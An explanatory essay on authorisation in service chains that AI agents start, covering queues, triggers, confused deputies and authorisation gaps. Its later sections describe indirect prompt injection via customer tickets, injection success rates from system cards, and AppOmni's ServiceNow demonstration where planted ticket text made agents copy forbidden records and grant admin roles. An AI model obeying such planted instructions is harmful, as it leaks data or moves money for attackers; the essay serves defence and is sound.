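# Authorisation in multi-hop service chains used by AI agents

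## How one request becomes a chain of services

Authorisation is the decision whether a given person or program may take a given action on a given object at that moment. This was fairly simple when one program did a whole job, because the program could look up the user's rights just before it acted. Much business software now splits such a job among a chain of separate programs. A refund request may pass through five or six of them, run by different teams and sometimes different companies, and each acts with its own permissions. Increasingly, an AI agent, meaning a language model that chooses and makes calls to tools such as APIs and databases, makes the first call in the chain. Authorisation in multi-hop service chains is the problem of keeping all the later work within the rights of the requester, the person or organisation for whom the chain started.

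### The parts of a chain

Programs use application programming interfaces (APIs) to send each other requests, known as API calls. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, treats an API as a set of commands, or endpoints, for working on data. An API call over the web has an address that identifies the endpoint, headers with short labelled fields such as the caller's credentials, and a body with the details. A call to a shop's refund API would carry the order number and the amount in its body, and the reply would report whether the shop had accepted the request.

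A call from outside the company usually arrives first at an API gateway, which hosts many APIs. The gateway works out which endpoint the request is for, applies that endpoint's rules (who may call it and how many times a minute), and forwards the request to a running copy of the service that handles it. The caller sees a single API, although there may be many services behind it.

AWS's *Creating event-driven architectures with Lambda* shows why engineers avoid having each service call the next one and wait for the answer. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and Lambda is its service for running small programs on demand.) In its example, a program that creates an order calls a second program to take the payment, and the second calls a third to write the invoice. While the third runs, the other two wait, and the shop pays for all three. The chain can run only as fast as its slowest program. If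 the invoice fails, the payment program may have to reverse the charge or try the invoice again. One remedy is to put a queue between the programs.

A queue is a store of messages that one component writes and another reads later. AWS's *What is Amazon Simple Queue Service?* describes Amazon's version. When a reader picks up a message, the queue hides it from other readers for a set time, and the reader deletes it after finishing the work. If the reader crashes first, the message becomes available again when the hiding period ends, so retries need almost no extra work. A standard queue guarantees delivery at least once but sometimes delivers a message twice, so the reader has to handle repeats. An unread message stays for four days by default and fourteen at most, so a component may act on a request days after another component sent it.

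An event is a record that something happened, which the system delivers to components that react to it. The program that publishes an event needs no information about which components will respond, whereas a queue message is usually work for a known reader. In an AWS example, a customer uploads a photo, the storage service publishes an event, and the event triggers a program that makes thumbnails, though nothing in the upload service refers to thumbnails.

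The thumbnail program is a serverless function, a small program that the cloud provider runs whenever a chosen event occurs. The provider manages the servers, and the customer pays only while the function is running. *ALPS* (Shin, Kim and Lee, 2026) distinguishes three ways to start a function: a web request that comes through a gateway, a direct call from another function, and an event such as a file upload, a database change or a message on a queue. With a queue, the cloud platform checks for messages and starts the function when it finds any. AWS lets a standard function run for up to 15 minutes and recommends the service mainly for work that takes a second or less.

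A database can also start work through a trigger, which is code it runs automatically when a program adds, changes or deletes a row. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a trigger runs in the same transaction as the statement that set it off, so if either fails, the database undoes both, according to the manual page *Overview of Trigger Behavior*. A trigger can also write to a table that has its own triggers, and PostgreSQL sets no direct limit on how long such a cascade can be.

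A chain often extends outside the company through a webhook, an HTTP request that one system sends to another to report an event. The receiver registers a web address in advance, and the sender posts to it. Since anyone on the internet can post to a public address, the sender usually attaches a signature computed from the message and a secret key that both sides hold. The receiver checks that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if the body has been altered. The payments company Stripe, for instance, uses webhooks to notify a shop that a customer's bank has confirmed a payment. Stripe asks the receiver to confirm receipt quickly, before starting any slow work.

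Engineers accept all these parts mostly for reasons of scale and organisation. A shop can take orders much faster than it can process payments, so a queue holds the orders while the payment service works through them at a steady pace. A step that fails can run again without the customer noticing. Separate teams can also change their own parts more freely. AWS gives the example of a rewards service whose team switches to a new vendor with a new API and forgets to warn the teams whose programs call the service. If those programs publish events instead of calling the service directly, the teams need much less coordination. Splitting up the work also helps security, because a single function that handled every task would need the permissions for every task.

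The arrangement has drawbacks. Every network hop adds a variable delay. Parts of the system can temporarily hold different records of an order's state, and because callers do not wait, returning a result to them takes extra work. Each function also writes its own log, so AWS advises engineers to give every event a transaction identifier and to log that identifier at each step.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

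Access rules apply to principals, meaning any person, program or service that can hold permissions and that a rule can name. Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, and authorisation then determines whether to allow it. Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Privilege Escalation in Polyglot Microservices via Agentic Program Analysis*, give the example of a user, Alice, who asks a company's system for the developer role. Verifying Alice's credentials is authentication, and checking whether she may have that role is authorisation. Her request crosses a gateway, a profile service and an account service, and any of them could make the authorisation check. The programmers of each service must decide which checks it will make and which it can assume another service has already made.

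After a user logs in, an identity service issues a token, a short piece of data that the caller attaches to later requests as proof of the login, so the user doesn't have to type a password for each one. One common format, the JSON Web Token (JWT), contains a few statements (this is Ben, he works in support, this token expires at five o'clock) and the issuer's signature, which lets a service verify the token without contacting the issuer. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them.

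A component runs under a service identity, which has its own permissions. For a serverless function, this identity is called the execution role. In *The Dark Side of Flexibility*, Liu, Yang and colleagues describe a function as a package of code plus an execution role, which determines which other services and data the code can reach. On AWS Lambda, the platform assumes the role automatically whenever the function runs, as AWS's *Defining Lambda Event Function permissions with an execution role* explains. The role that AWS creates by default permits little more than writing logs, so developers add any other permissions the function needs, such as the right to update a database table. The function keeps no permanent credentials. It receives temporary ones each time it runs, with the same permissions no matter whose request triggered it.

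A request inside a company can carry two identities, the user's and the calling service's. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend that every service authenticate and authorise both at every hop. For work with no user behind it, such as a nightly job that touches many customers' records, they suggest a service account, which is a user entry that represents the job and has its own permissions. They explain that an organisation may instead do all its checking at the gateway, because clients present certificates, API keys, several types of token and older kinds of ticket, and application developers find it hard to handle every combination correctly. The entry check, which is the authorisation decision at the first API call of a chain, leaves a gap in authorisation at later hops if used alone.

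### What an AI agent does when it calls a tool

A language model produces text, so it can describe a refund but cannot make one. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out how the model and the software around it divide the work:

1. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, with a schema for each that specifies what inputs the tool takes.
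2. If the model selects a tool, its reply contains a structured request: the tool's name and the arguments.
3. The application, which is ordinary code, reads those arguments and runs the operation, whether that is a database query or a call to another company's API.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model asks for another tool or writes its final answer, and the loop continues until it stops asking.

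The model receives only a tool's schema and result, not the code behind it. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers. More often, the developer's application makes the call, using whatever credentials the developer has given it.

Many developers connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard whose maintainers counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July 2026. Over the web, a tool call under this standard is an HTTP request. The call's arguments are in the body, but since the July version the tool's name must appear in a header, so a gateway can route or authorise the call without opening the body.

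### Ben's refund

Suppose Ben, a support worker at an online shop, may refund up to $100 on orders from the northern region. He works through an AI agent that reads customers' tickets. Strangers write these tickets, so they could contain prompt injections (text written so that a model follows it as an instruction). The agent can also use Ben's token to look up orders and call the shop's refund API.

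A customer writes that a kettle from order 7731 arrived broken. The order comes from the northern region, and the kettle cost $95. Ben tells the agent to refund the kettle. The model replies with a request for the refund tool, and the agent's application turns this into an API call with Ben's token attached.

The gateway verifies the token, finds that Ben has the support role, and checks that the amount in the request body is under $100. It forwards the request to the refund service, which puts the message {order 7731, amount 95} on a queue and replies at once that it has accepted the refund. The agent tells Ben that the refund was accepted, and he opens the next ticket before any money has moved.

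Moments later the cloud platform reads the message from the queue and starts a serverless function, which adds a row to the refund table. Both the read and the write use the function's own role. AWS notes that Lambda, for example, uses the function's execution role to read from a queue. The new row in the refund table sets off a trigger.

By default, PostgreSQL would run this trigger as the role that caused the change, which here is the function's role. The shop's engineers chose SECURITY DEFINER instead, a setting that runs the trigger's code with the rights of the code's owner, which in this shop also owns the table. With this setting, the function needs no permission on the payout table, which was a sensible reason to choose it. The trigger adds a payout row for $95.

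A sender program picks up new payout rows and reports each one to the payment provider in a webhook signed with the company's key. Stripe's webhooks use the same mechanism in the other direction, from the provider to the shop. The sender is separate from the trigger because a database can't undo a web request the way it can undo a row, so the request has to wait until the transaction is complete. The provider checks the signature, confirms receipt and pays the customer.

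| Step | Input | Identity it runs under | Check | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent calls the refund API | Ben's instruction and the customer's ticket | Ben, through his token | None before the call | API call with order 7731, amount 95 and Ben's token |
| Gateway | The API call | The gateway's service identity | The token is valid, Ben has the support role, the amount is at most $100 | The request, to the refund service |
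| Refund service | The request | The refund service's own identity | This service may write to the queue | Message {order 7731, amount 95} |
| Serverless function | The message | The function's execution role | The role may read the queue and add rows to the refund table | A refund row |
| Database trigger | The new refund row | The table owner | The owner may add rows to the payout table | A payout row for $95 |
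| Webhook sender | The new payout row | The sender's service identity, with the company's signing key | The sender may read the payout table | A signed webhook |
| Payment provider | The webhook | The provider's own systems | The signature matches the company's key | $95 to the customer |

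## Why one check at the entrance is not enough

Suppose order 7731 comes from the southern region after all. Ben may refund only northern orders, so he is not authorised to make this refund. Perhaps he misread the ticket, or the customer typed the wrong order number. The chain pays the refund anyway, without any component malfunctioning.

As before, Ben's request passes the gateway's checks on token, role and amount. The gateway cannot check the region, because the request carries only an order number and the regions are in the shop's order records. The serverless function can look up order 7731 and find that it is southern, but the queue message contains nothing about Ben. The function's role may add refund rows for any region, so the database accepts the row. The usual checks by the trigger, the webhook sender and the payment provider then all succeed, and the customer gets $95 that Ben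 had no right to send.

A stricter rule inside the function would not help. Suppose Mara, a manager, may refund orders from both regions. If she requests the same refund as Ben, the function receives an identical message, so any rule will give both requests the same answer. Refusing every southern refund would stop Mara as well as Ben. Either the function needs more information or an earlier component has to make the decision.

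### The compiler and the billing file

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that, like the function, has wide permissions and ends up using them for someone who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. The compiler collected statistics on how people used the programming language and saved them to a file in the same directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were also in that directory, and one user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the debugging output file. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and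 let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considers several checks that a programmer might add to the compiler, and none of them works well. The compiler could refuse to write into other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write debugging output into the system directory, but that directory didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate access to it. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to add every new one to the list of blocked files. The code that wrote the output was correct until the engineers gave the compiler extra permission for the statistics. Ben's shop could have a similar problem. Its refund function is correct as long as every support worker may refund every order, but it becomes wrong when the shop introduces regional limits,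 even though nobody has changed the code.

Hardy concludes that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission, and could not specify which to use for a particular write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" and choose one. Under the user's authority, the attempt to open the billing file would have failed, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

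He preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and give the holder the right to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not pass one for the billing file without having it. The compiler would hold a separate capability for its statistics. In the shop, Ben would have capabilities for northern orders only, and his request would include one of these instead of an order number, which anybody can type.

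Capabilities stop many confused-deputy attacks but not all of them. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved this with a small formal programming language in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. In the remaining attacks, the adversary never supplies a target. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) describes one of their examples, in which the adversary controls a condition in the program and so determines which privileged write the deputy makes. In the shop, this could be a "damaged in transit" flag that makes the function issue a refund without waiting for the return. Rajani and colleagues found restrictions under which capabilities do prevent every such attack, but they concede that a language so restricted is useless for almost all practical purposes. They turned to tracking where data came from, which a later section covers.

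### Complete mediation

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They wrote that this principle requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They also wrote that engineers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the system must update those results whenever someone's authority changes.

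The refund chain obeys much of this, taken literally. The database does check the insertion of the refund row, but the chain fails on the source of the request, because the database identifies the function as the source and has no record of Ben. The queue message also works as a remembered result. The refund service writes it after the gateway has approved the request, and its presence on the queue is enough for the function to pay. With the queue settings described earlier, the payment can happen up to fourteen days later. If Ben moves to another department in the meantime, nothing updates the message.

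Saltzer and Schroeder also noted that withdrawing access is awkward while someone is using it. Letting the person finish may be unacceptable if the data turn out to be sensitive, but cutting them off at once may cause serious disruption. A shop that wants to cancel a refund halfway through its service chain faces the same choice.

AI agents add another party whose authority the system has to account for. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that the user who requested the task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may all be different parties. They apply complete mediation to every tool call and ask whether the right principal has authorised this particular action within the scope of the task, which is a much better check than asking whether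 the agent has a valid token. In a chain like Ben's, though, the tool call is only the first step, so a check there is still an entry check. Its value depends on how much it can establish about what the later steps will do.

### The gap in symbols

Write each right as a pair of an operation and an object, such as (refund, order 7731). Let A(u) be the set of rights of the requester u, and let A(p) be the set of rights of p, the service that carries out the last action. A request sets off a series of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. The entry check tests whether

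a₁ ∈ A(u),

and the system lets the last action go ahead if

aₙ ∈ A(p).

Nothing checks whether the user is allowed to take the last action in the chain (aₙ ∈ A(u)). Ben's first action, a₁, is a call to the refund API for an amount under $100, which he is allowed to make. The last action, aₙ, is a payment on a southern order, which the shop's services are allowed to make but Ben is not.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) defines a confused deputy roughly as one that, in response to a user's request, exercises a right the user lacks. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the same condition for an AI agent. In its example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access for administrative work, runs the query. The mismatch between their rights is easy to spot because the chain has only one hop.

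Gallo counts in A(u) all the actions that a requester is entitled to cause, including those that someone else performs. This is because Ben has no permission on the payout table, and the shop would not want to give him any, but it does want him to be able to cause a payout for a northern kettle. Similarly, a customer can have a payment service move money without having any rights inside the bank.

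This reading requires a translation, because Ben's rights concern refunds and regions while the database's rules concern tables and rows. Gallo assumes that the organisation supplies a correct translation, and notes that an overly permissive one will allow bad actions. In the shop, someone would have to specify that adding a refund row for order 7731 counts as refunding a southern order.

Gallo also proves a general version of the difficulty with Ben and Mara. No system can have all of these at once:

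- services decide from the permissions that a program holds, without regard to which request caused the action;
- services hold some authority of their own, beyond what the request gives them;
- no request can cause an action outside the requester's rights.

The proof uses any right that the function has and Ben lacks, such as refunding order 7731. If the system checks only the function's permissions, it must make the same decision for Ben as for Mara. The function has the right, so the system approves both requests. Gallo thinks it is impractical to strip services of their own authority, and so gives up the first property.

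The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and I think it is mainly useful for ruling out some tempting fixes. For example, binding a token to its holder's cryptographic key doesn't help here, because that stops a thief from using a stolen copy, whereas the function legitimately holds the credentials it uses.

### When one check would suffice

There are chains for which a single check is enough. Suppose the gateway works out what the final action will be, looking up whatever facts it needs, and confirms that the action is within the requester's rights. Nothing further along has to repeat the work if three conditions hold:

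1. The checked request fixes every later action.
2. Nobody can reach the later steps by another route.
3. Neither the rights nor the data change before the last action takes place.

Under these conditions, the chain carries out exactly the action the gateway approved, the approval is still valid when it does so, and no final action occurs without approval. If any condition does not hold, it is easy to construct a failure.

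The refund request specifies an order and an amount, but not where the money goes if a later step reads the customer's bank details from a profile. Anyone who can edit that profile can then influence who is paid. Even less of an agent's work is determined at the start, because the model chooses its second tool call after reading the result of the first. Approving the first call therefore cannot cover the second.

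Requests can also reach the refund service by other routes. A different program may have permission to write to the queue, an engineer may add a refund row by hand, or a caller inside the company's network may connect directly to the service. *Microservices security*, a guide from the web-security organisation OWASP, cites NIST's advice that components should authenticate each other so that nobody can bypass the gateway with a direct, anonymous connection. This keeps out unknown callers, but a known internal service can still request things that its own users aren't allowed to have. Trusting a cloud service as a sender creates a similar risk. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* explains that a receiver's rule may authorise the service no matter who configured that service.

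Changes over time are the hardest to rule out when there is a queue. The shop may lower Ben's limit while his message waits, or another worker may refund the same order first. If the queue delivers the message twice, the shop may make two payments for one approval.

All three conditions are realistic for a simple request that one service answers immediately, such as fetching a document. They become much less realistic as a chain adds queues, triggers and outside companies.

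### Requiring both sets of rights

The obvious repair is to carry Ben's identity along and require every action to lie within his rights and the service's rights, that is, aᵢ ∈ A(u) ∩ A(p). This blocks the southern refund. It also blocks some work that the shop needs:

| Action | Ben may do it himself | The service may do it | Result of requiring both | What the shop wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
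| Refund a northern order for $95 | Yes | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Refund southern order 7731 | No | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Add a payout row for an approved refund | No | Yes | Refuse | Allow |
| Write an entry in the audit log | No | Yes | Refuse | Allow |

The payout row is no longer a problem if we count what Ben may cause as well as what he may do himself. The audit log is harder to handle because the shop keeps it partly to catch misconduct by people like Ben, so giving him a general right to write to it would defeat the purpose. Tymshare's statistics file posed the same problem, since the compiler had to write to it on behalf of users who had no such permission. Hardy warned anyone looking for a solution without capabilities to remember that file.

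Java and Microsoft's .NET platform adopted a version of this repair, which Abadi and Fournet (2003) describe in *Access Control based on Execution History*. Each piece of code gets a fixed set of permissions based on its origin, so code from an unknown website might have access only to temporary files. While the program runs, the system keeps a stack, a list of the functions that have started but not finished. A sensitive operation goes ahead only if all the code on the stack has permission for it. A trusted library therefore loses its extra permissions during a call from untrusted code.

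The designers had to allow exceptions. Fournet and Gordon's *Stack Inspection* explains that trusted code can override the inspection of its callers for a chosen permission and so take responsibility for using it. A library could use an override to write to its log even if its caller lacks permission to do so. Each override makes a confused deputy possible again for that permission. Abadi and Fournet call such overrides dangerous and advise programmers to use them only after adequate checking.

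Stack inspection also ignores code that has already finished, which matters a great deal for service chains. Suppose a trusted library calls an untrusted routine, the routine changes the name of a file and returns, and the library then deletes the file with that name. The check ignores the untrusted routine because it is no longer on the stack when the deletion happens. Queues create this situation by design, because the sender has usually finished before the reader starts. Abadi and Fournet proposed that a program's current rights should shrink whenever less trusted code runs, and stay reduced after that code returns unless trusted code explicitly restores them. In the example, the library would lose the right to delete files, so the deletion would fail. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann (2007), in *Beyond stack inspection*, judged this history-based approach safe but found that it may block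 code that should be allowed to run.

Gallo distinguishes the audit log from the southern refund more precisely. A service's own housekeeping, such as recording the compiler's statistics, originates with the service, so only the service's rights apply. If the request specifies the target, the requester must have been entitled to cause the action. In the shop, the engineers choose the audit log and Ben chooses the order, so the function may write to the log under its own authority but needs Ben's authority to refund order 7731.

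This rule seems right to me, but it depends heavily on sorting the actions correctly. Gallo acknowledges that an attacker could influence a service into treating an action as its own when a request caused it, and leaves the problem to future work. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) shows that restricting which programs may act on their own account is insufficient, because a permitted program may still do so in response to someone's request. Its proof that confused deputies cannot occur assumes complete mediation and a correct record of which request caused each effect. Engineers can probably meet that standard by hand for a short list of housekeeping actions with fixed targets, but it is harder to meet for an agent that decides for itself which records to update. In both cases, the requester's identity has to reach the later steps in a trustworthy form, and signed context is one way to carry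 it.

### Flaws between services in real code

Li and colleagues, whose example of Alice and the developer role appeared earlier, provide the best evidence of how often programmers leave this gap open in services that call each other directly. In May 2026 they reported on NEO, a tool that combines a language model with conventional program analysis to find places where users can exceed their rights.

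Something similar to Alice's request can happen in Mall4cloud, a shopping application with nearly 6,000 stars on GitHub. In Li and colleagues' simplified version, a profile service confirms that the user has logged in and forwards the requested role to an account service. The account service validates the token and checks that the user may change roles. Neither service checks which role the user requested, so someone who replaces "developer" with "admin" in the request becomes an administrator. A reviewer who read only one service's code could easily conclude that the other service made the remaining checks.

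NEO looks for such gaps in stages. The model first identifies privileged operations from names, comments and the code itself, since no standard list would include a function that sets a user's role. NEO then traces whether outside data can reach these operations. Within each service, it follows data from its entry points to any privileged operation or outgoing call. It links services by matching each outgoing call to the endpoint that receives it, for instance by web address or message topic name. Because the model uses the same few search commands for every programming language, NEO can trace a path that begins in Java and continues in Python. Finally, the model follows each path, finds the checks and assesses whether they cover what the operation does. A separate logic solver discards paths whose conditions cannot all be true at once.

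Li and colleagues ran NEO on 25 open-source applications with 6.2 million lines of code in seven languages. It produced 51 reports, of which 39 were real flaws and 24 were new. Its precision (the share of reports that were real) was therefore 76.5%. The often-quoted figures of 81.0% precision and 85.0% recall (the share of known flaws it found) apply only to four of the applications, which together had 20 verified flaws. NEO itself had discovered two of those 20, and it found 15 of the 18 that had been reported before.

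Comparisons suggest that both halves of NEO's design matter. NEO found 39 of 42 flaws. CodeQL, the analysis engine on which NEO is built, examines each service separately and found seven, even with NEO's validation stage added. An agent that explored the code with ordinary text-search commands found 15, including two that NEO missed. When Li and colleagues limited NEO to a standard list of privileged operations, it found only 14. NEO took about 1.6 hours and cost about $18 per application.

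Some of the flaws do not involve crossing between services, as CodeQL's seven show. NEO found one in Newbee Mall, another shopping application, in a single function that marks an order as paid. The function checks that the order is awaiting payment but not that it belongs to the user, so any logged-in customer can mark someone else's order as paid. The neighbouring function for cancelling an order does check ownership. This is very close to Ben's case, since the program approves the type of action without checking whether the user may perform it on that particular object.

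Li and colleagues audited 20 of NEO's searches from one application by hand. Of the ten that traced data or function calls, seven returned results that were too broad and five missed something. Calls that a program chooses only while running are especially hard to follow. Eight of NEO's twelve false alarms came from mistaking code that runs in the user's browser for server code, and the other four came from overlooking a real check, such as one in a configuration file.

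The study did not cover faulty configuration, so it could miss a function with an overly broad execution role, like the one in Ben's chain, if the function's code was correct. Its sample also consists of popular public projects, several of them demonstrations or benchmarks, so although the 24 new flaws show that the mistake is easy to make and hard to spot, we can't use them to estimate how common it is in commercial systems.

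### At the gateway or in each service

A company could react to the Mall4cloud flaw by moving all authorisation to the gateway. The appeal, as *Microservices security* describes it, is that one component enforces the rules for everything behind it, and the services need no access control of their own. Security staff have one set of rules to review, and a team that forgets to write a check cannot expose the whole company.

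OWASP's guide nevertheless calls checking at the edge "useful but fundamentally limited" and recommends always combining it with other methods. The technology consultancy INNOQ (2025) considers this misleading and argues that the limits depend on the product and on what the service needs. Its talk *The Edge Strikes Back* (2025) supports this argument with heimdall, a proxy that applies fine-grained rules before a request reaches any service. INNOQ considers reading documents a good use of edge checks, because the service that displays them becomes simpler and every exposed endpoint is subject to the same access control.

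INNOQ has a point, as Ben's refund illustrates. The gateway could have looked up order 7731, found that it was southern and turned Ben away, which would have prevented this payment. But the gateway would then need access to the order records, and the people who maintain it would need to know how regions affect refunds. The same applies to every other rule in every other service. The lookup would also delay each request, and its result would describe the order at the time of the call, which may be days before the function runs. Programs that write directly to the queue would bypass the check.

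Apache APISIX's *API Gateway Security Best Practices* assigns authentication, broad authorisation rules and traffic limits to the gateway, and leaves business rules and checks on who owns a particular object to the services behind it. This division is telling because the makers of a gateway might have reason to claim more for their product. The guide also notes that OWASP's 2023 list of API risks ranks failures of object-level authorisation, the kind of check missing in Newbee Mall, first. Chandramouli and Butcher go further and advise checking both the user and the calling service at every hop.

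The more services there are that could make a check, the easier it is for each team to assume that another has made it. Mall4cloud is an example of this weakness. A company can reduce the risk by writing its rules centrally and applying them in each service, which asks a shared policy component whether the user may perform the action on the object. Someone still has to make sure that each request to that component includes the object. In Mall4cloud, a central rule that checked only whether Alice may change roles, and not which ones, would still have allowed her request.

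For Ben's shop, I would keep the checks on the token, the role and the amount at the gateway and put the regional check in the refund service. That service already handles orders and is the last component to receive the request with Ben's token attached. This would stop the southern refund on the normal route. But the function after the queue would still pay out on any message that reached it, including one that the refund service never wrote.

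## How an attacker reaches the chain through an AI agent

The southern refund was an employee's mistake. An outsider exploiting the same gap would ordinarily need a stolen token or a support worker's account to get past the gateway. But Ben's AI agent reads tickets, which any customer can write, and makes calls with Ben's token. An attacker who can steer the agent with text in a ticket therefore needs no access of their own to the refund API.

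### From a ticket to a valid API call

Security researchers call the technique indirect prompt injection, because the attacker plants the instruction in material that the model will read later instead of typing it into the conversation. In Ben's shop, it could work as follows:

1. An attacker opens a ticket as an ordinary customer. Along with a complaint about a kettle, the text contains a passage, worded as an instruction to whoever handles the ticket, that calls for a refund on a particular order.
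2. Ben asks the agent to summarise the morning's tickets. He does not ask for any refunds.
3. The application fetches the tickets and adds them to the conversation, so the model receives Ben's request and the attacker's passage together, both as text.
4. If the attack succeeds, the model treats the passage as part of its task and replies with a request for the refund tool, including the attacker's order number.
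5. The application turns this into an API call and attaches Ben's token, as it does for every refund.

The gateway finds a valid token, the support role and an amount under $100, so it forwards the request. It can't detect the attack from this information, because the call is identical to one that Ben might have wanted. Similarly, the serverless function couldn't distinguish Ben's requests from Mara's earlier, because it received the same message for both. If the attacker chooses a southern order, they even get a refund that Ben had no right to make, because the regional check is missing.

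Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an attacker who sends an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal correspondence to an outside address. When a user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the instructions and may follow them as if the user had given them. The attacker doesn't have to know who uses an agent, because they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. A demonstration against the database service Supabase and the attack on the coding tool Cline, both covered later, also began with text that an outsider could submit.

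### How often the attacks succeed

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Its system card reports two quite different tests, both run by the security company Gray Swan.

One test uses a fixed set of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios covering coding, tool calls and computer use. Gray Swan took the attacks from public competitions and kept those that worked on several models. Each attack is meant to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or making an unwanted payment. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, they succeeded in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and in 24% to 53% against most of the others.

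In this test, the Claude models had Anthropic's general filters for dangerous requests but no defences specific to prompt injection. The filters redirected 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, which resisted the attacks about equally well. The test used the public versions of other developers' models, which may have included extra safeguards.

In the other test, an attacking program improves its attempts by trial and error. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against newer ones. Anthropic ran this test with and without probes, which check tool results for signs of planted instructions before the model acts on those results.

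| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts | Adaptive attacks: scenarios broken within 200 attempts, without probes | The same, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1%, 0.7%, 1.0% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4%, 3.6%, 4.8% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6%, 4.9%, 6.5% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 does best against the fixed attacks but worse than Opus 5 against the adaptive ones. The adaptive attacker succeeded in 9.26% of individual attempts against Fable 5.1 without probes and 2.05% with them. Anthropic describes these conditions as deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers don't know the target system and risk detection with each attempt. The risk of detection is lower in a support inbox, though, because customers write odd and repetitive tickets every day and a failed injection may look like one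 more of them.

The figure for tool calls is probably the most relevant to an agent like Ben's. None of the fixed attacks there succeeded against Fable 5.1 within fifteen attempts. Nearly all the successful attacks involved agents that control a screen. These results are reassuring for a shop that uses this model and faces reused attacks, but they are weaker evidence about new attacks written for the shop, or about the many companies that use other models.

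Injection success rates have also fallen quickly. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, Claude Opus 4.8 followed 31.5% of injection attempts in a browser test in May without safeguards, and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for its successor, Opus 5, across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. The Decoder also reports that Opus 5's rate on Gray Swan's fixed attacks was 2.0% within fifteen attempts. In the September card, that rate is 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results. A low rate therefore depends a good deal on which attacks are included.

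Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model's results were similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings. Fable 5.2 succeeded Fable 5.1 in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

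Anthropic adds a further defence in its coding tool, Claude Code, where a classifier checks the agent's calls before they are made and blocks those that seem dangerous. An attack then has to get past both the probes on incoming text and the classifier on outgoing calls. The classifier can miss a harmful call that looks routine, such as a $95 refund from Ben's agent, which issues them all day. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites an evaluation in which Claude Code's permission system missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. The evaluators deliberately made the scenarios ambiguous about what the user had authorised, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use, but an attacker would aim for this kind of ambiguity.

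### The ServiceNow tickets

In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security software for online business applications, published a demonstration of an attack that passed through two agents. The attack targeted Now Assist, the AI part of ServiceNow, a platform many companies use for help-desk tickets and internal requests. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One agent reads tickets and sorts them into categories, and the other can read, create and update records across a large group of related tables.

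Costello also created a user with very few rights, who could open tickets but not read anyone else's. As this user, he opened a ticket and used its description to instruct any agent reading it to fetch another ticket's description and copy it into this one before carrying on. He added that the agent could enlist other agents if it could not do this itself. ServiceNow's access rules barred the user from the other ticket, and its protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

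The administrator then asked the sorting agent to deal with the new ticket. The agent read the planted text and asked for help. The platform found the record-management agent and passed it the work. That agent read the forbidden ticket and wrote its contents into the attacker's ticket, where the low-privileged user could read them because he owned the ticket. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records out of the company.

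Both agents acted with the administrator's privileges because Now Assist agents, unless configured otherwise, run with the rights of whoever started the conversation, not those of the ticket's author. Section two considered a defence that carries the requester's identity along the chain and checks it at every step. That defence would not stop this attack, because the requester is the administrator, who may read the forbidden ticket and edit the attacker's. In the earlier notation, every action aᵢ belongs to A(u), so every check passes. The ticket's author had no right to read the forbidden ticket, but no component treated him as a requester.

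Three default settings made it possible for one agent to enlist the other:

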